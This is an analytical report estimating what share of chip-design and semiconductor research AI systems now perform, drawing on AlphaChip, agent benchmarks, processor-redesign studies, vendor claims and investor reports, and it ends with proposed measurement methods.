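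Suppose a chip project used to take 1,000 hours of engineers' work. Writing circuit code took 100 of those hours, and arranging the large modules inside 50 blocks took another 50. AI now writes 90% of the code, but engineers spend 60 hours giving it instructions and reviewing the results. AI also arranges the modules in 25 of the blocks without help. In total, AI has replaced 65 hours of the engineers' work.

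| What the firm could report | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of circuit code that AI writes | 90% |
| Share of blocks that AI arranges | 50% |
| Time saved on writing code | 40% |
| Share of all the engineers' work that AI does | 6.5% |
| f_H, if equipment makes up 30% of research | 4.6% |

Time saved can also understate f_H. If AI tests a thousand circuit variants that nobody would otherwise have tried, it adds to research without saving engineers any time. Project length is an even poorer guide to f_H, because a firm can also finish sooner by hiring more engineers or reusing parts of an older design.

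The answer also depends on which year's tasks are counted. Ordinary design software has placed and wired small components for decades, so computers already do far more than 20% of what a chip engineer did by hand in 1970. Since the historical r already includes the benefit of that software, f_H should cover only tasks that engineers still did at the start of the forecast.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

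Google's AlphaChip automates floorplanning, the step in which engineers arrange the large modules within a block. It places components on an empty grid one at a time and receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. Before working on a new block, it trains on blocks from earlier chips. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that AlphaChip needed less than six hours to match or beat engineers' layouts on power, performance and area. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the same work takes people weeks or months.

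Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, as well as seven in Google's Axion processor. The chip designer MediaTek has extended AlphaChip for its own products.

Other researchers doubt that AlphaChip beats older methods. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with human layouts, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the critics had skipped AlphaChip's practice stage, stopped its training too early and given it a twentieth of the usual number of programs for collecting experience. They also objected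 that the test chips used outdated manufacturing processes.

In their reply, Goldie and colleagues described a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks, in which Google's engineers ranked layouts without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. Google could not name the programs under its software licences.

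Cheng and colleagues then repeated their study with Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip, about ten times as many experience collectors, twice as many training rounds and new 7-nanometre test cases. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better than AlphaChip, and annealing used far less computation. The score that AlphaChip optimizes was only weakly related to the quality of the finished chip. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published work by outsiders that reproduced the original claims.

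The repeat study deals with most of Google's objections, so the public evidence that AlphaChip beats the best older methods is weak. AlphaChip may still work well on Google's own blocks, but outsiders can't test that. Google has a strong financial reason to use the best layouts it can get, and Goldie and colleagues recall that the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts.

The size of the task matters more for f_H than who is right in this dispute. Floorplanning is one step in physical layout, which is one stage of design. Converting a count of 25 layouts into a share of research requires knowing how many blocks the chip has and how much of the engineers' time each layout replaced.

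### General-purpose agents and physical layout

Newer systems use language models that can read project files, write scripts and run design software. In *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (2026), the start-up Nova-Silicon tested several of these systems on one industrial design, with 99 large modules that filled 71% of an L-shaped area. It scored each layout from 0 to 100, mainly on whether signals would arrive on time and whether the wiring would fit.

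| Who made the layout | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | 91.9 (one layout) | 91.9 |
| Nova-Silicon's specialised system | 58.0 | 81.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose agent | 31.2 | 64.8 |

The human layout came from an earlier project, and Nova-Silicon had no record of how long it took. The test also covered only one design, and the company built both the test and the winning system. Still, the best AI layout was clearly worse than the engineer's on a realistic problem, even though GPT-6 Astra could run the design software and measure its own attempts.

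*PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 models on 353 physical design tasks and found that they were substantially better at understanding the concepts than at carrying out the work with real tools. An engineer can therefore get useful advice from a model that couldn't yet take over the task.

### Architecture

The strongest result in architecture comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) let AI agents redesign an open-source processor that people had been developing for more than a decade (*From Seed to BLOOM*). The agents looked for bottlenecks, proposed changes, wrote the circuit code and tested the results without human help. In less than a month, they made the processor 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs and increased its area by 33%.

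Some of the work required careful diagnosis. For example, one agent found that separate parts of the processor's cache were labelling their memory requests with the same number, so the memory handled the requests one at a time. Fixing this cut the time spent waiting for them by 7–32%, depending on the program.

The speed-up was smaller on a more modern manufacturing process. The agents had tuned the design for an old 130-nanometre process whose specifications are public. When Cui and colleagues tried it on a commercial 16-nanometre process, the slowest path through the circuit was about 14% longer than in the original processor, which reduces the overall speed-up from 2.34-fold to about 1.6-fold. Confidentiality rules prevented them from showing the agents any data from the commercial process.

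That problem may be smaller inside a large chip firm, which could run its own AI on its own data. However, commercial processors are harder to improve. The agents were partly catching up, since they started with a processor that lagged behind the industry's best and added features that earlier research had already described. People also spent many months designing the system in which the agents worked.

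### Circuit code and verification

Google has used AI to improve circuits in commercial products. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests code, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. Google checked that the circuit still worked correctly and added the change to an upcoming TPU. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. The agent also found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a job that previously took people months.

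These are the company's own examples of successes, and it gives no figure for how much of the TPU's design work AlphaEvolve does. Improving a circuit that already works is easier to automate than designing one from scratch, because a computer can check whether the new version does the same thing with fewer parts.

Building larger circuits is harder. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested four AI agents on writing the circuit code for hardware that runs small language models, which takes thousands of lines. A second set of tasks had them speed up a design that already worked. The two best agents, Sol 5.6 and Fable 5.1, scored about 25 out of 100. The score multiplies the success rates on the two sets of tasks, so an agent that succeeded half the time on each would get 25.

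Wang and colleagues took 69 designs that had passed every check and retested them with new inputs and conditions, and 45 failed. A typical fault left a wrong value in the circuit's memory that did not affect the output until several steps later. Showing the agents the first wrong value when a test failed halved the agent time needed for each accepted design.

This matters for f_H because finding faults is a large part of the work. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) cites common estimates that verification accounts for more than half the cost of designing a chip. If AI writes the code but engineers still have to verify it, AI has done the smaller part of the job. Agents write and run many of their own tests, but none of these studies measures how much verification AI does on a commercial chip.

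### From a short specification to a finished layout

Krishna and colleagues at Verkor, a company that sells chip design by AI agents, gave their agent Design Conductor a 219-word description of a simple processor. In 12 hours, it wrote the circuit code, tested it against a reference program and produced a layout file of the kind designers send to a factory. The processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, slightly below the target of 1.6, and performed about as well as a low-cost Intel chip from 2011.

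A second version of the agent worked on larger designs. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor 2.0* that it spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for a new way of compressing a language model's working memory. The agent chose the architecture itself and fitted the design onto a programmable chip, whose circuits engineers can set after manufacture. Verkor estimates that a dedicated chip would cover 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre process, while leading AI chips cover several hundred square millimetres on much denser processes.

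These are the vendor's own results, so the limits that Verkor reports are especially informative. Neither paper describes a manufactured chip. The first version sometimes treated circuit code as if it ran one line at a time and needed a very precise specification. Krishna and colleagues still expect experienced architects to guide such systems, and they found that human review was the main bottleneck for the second version.

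Agents are also starting to design analogue circuits, which process continuous signals and which engineers have traditionally drawn largely by hand. In *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026), separate agents read research papers, simulated candidate circuits, and drew and reviewed the layout. Such projects show that AI can attempt nearly every stage of designing a small circuit, but not how much of the work on a commercial AI chip it does.

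### What chip firms and investors report

Most of the industry's public figures measure design time. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article from the Chinese business press, reports that OpenAI and Broadcom designed their Jalapeño chip in about nine months, and that AI is cutting a typical design cycle from 18–24 months to less than a year. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* reports the start-up Cognichip's claim that its program shortens design from months to days. These figures don't separate the effect of AI taking over tasks from other causes of faster design.

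Commercial tools that could spread this kind of automation are still new. Synopsys has developed a platform with seven specialised agents. In September, Downing (2026) reported in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that it was due for general availability by the end of 2026. Most chip firms have therefore had little time to reorganise their work around it, although the largest may have built their own tools.

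Investors also expect much more automation than exists today. Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design. It raised $300 million in January 2026 at a $4 billion valuation, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding* (2026). NVIDIA's venture capital arm was among the investors.

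*Investing in Ricursive Intelligence* (2026), by another investor, Lightspeed, calls chip design "painfully manual", and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* estimates that human labour makes up 50–70% of design costs. Both firms profit if customers believe there is a lot left to automate. Still, their descriptions would be hard to explain if AI already did most of the design work.

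### Manufacturing research

The chip manufacturing start-up Substrate used AlphaEvolve to speed up the lithography simulations it runs to develop its manufacturing process. According to Google DeepMind, the simulations now run several times as fast, so Substrate can simulate much larger areas of a chip.

However, improving a piece of software is quite different from choosing the next experiment or working out why a batch of chips failed. Manufacturers keep many details of their advanced processes secret, so they could be using AI much more than this one example suggests.

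### Is f_H above 20%?

Since f_H covers manufacturers and toolmakers as well as chip designers, heavy automation of design may not be enough to reach 20%. The table shows how much of the thinking in chip design AI would have to do to reach 20%, assuming that equipment makes up 30% of hardware research and that AI does none of the thinking in manufacturing research. The first column is also an assumption, because none of these sources gives the true split.

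| Design's share of all the thinking | AI's share of design for f_H = 5% | AI's share of design for f_H = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29% | Even 100% is too little |
| 50% | 14% | 57% |
| 75% | 10% | 38% |

With an even split, AI would have to do more than half of the thinking in chip design to reach the threshold. That looks unlikely because the best AI layout on a realistic test is still worse than an engineer's, most of the retested circuits contained faults, and human review delays even small designs. Firms therefore probably hand over less than 20% of their research to AI. This judgement could be wrong if large firms have automated much more of their work than they disclose.

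The 5% that Davidson and colleagues assume in one of their 2026 simulations is easier to reach, since with an even split AI would need to do only 14% of the thinking in design. Some firms may already have reached that level, but it is unclear from the evidence whether the industry as a whole has.

The share of tasks that AI could readily take over is harder to estimate. It is probably higher than the share firms hand over today, because agents have improved quickly and companies need time to adopt them. Verkor went from a simple processor to a much larger accelerator within about five months. No study here tests whether firms could profitably automate a representative sample of chip research tasks within a year, so this version of f_H could be above or below 20%.

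### How firms could measure f_H

A chip firm could estimate AI's share of its research by listing the tasks in a project it finished before adopting AI, weighting each by its cost, and recording which ones AI now completes. It would then subtract the time people spend instructing the AI, reviewing its work and fixing its faults, including those that appear months later.

The firm's research budget provides a quicker estimate. If the firm divides its spending so that an extra dollar would produce the same amount of research whether spent on AI, engineers or equipment, then AI's share of the budget, expressed as a fraction, equals the percentage by which research grows when AI labour grows by 1%. This is what f_H represents in the simplest models. A firm that spent $50 million on AI, $650 million on engineers and $300 million on equipment would have an f_H of about 5%. The estimate is less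 reliable while the firm is still learning how much AI to buy.

The firm could measure f_H more directly with an experiment that doubles the AI budget for a random selection of blocks and keeps the engineers and equipment the same. If those blocks progressed about 15% faster, f_H would be about 20%, and if they progressed only 3.5% faster, it would be about 5%. The firm would need many blocks to detect such a small difference, because some are much harder to design than others.

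These results would cover only chip design. For process research, a manufacturer could let AI choose the settings for some batches of test wafers and have engineers choose them for others. It could then compare how many batches the AI and the engineers each needed to fix the same fault. This would show whether AI can replace the engineers' judgement, although both would still need the same production line.
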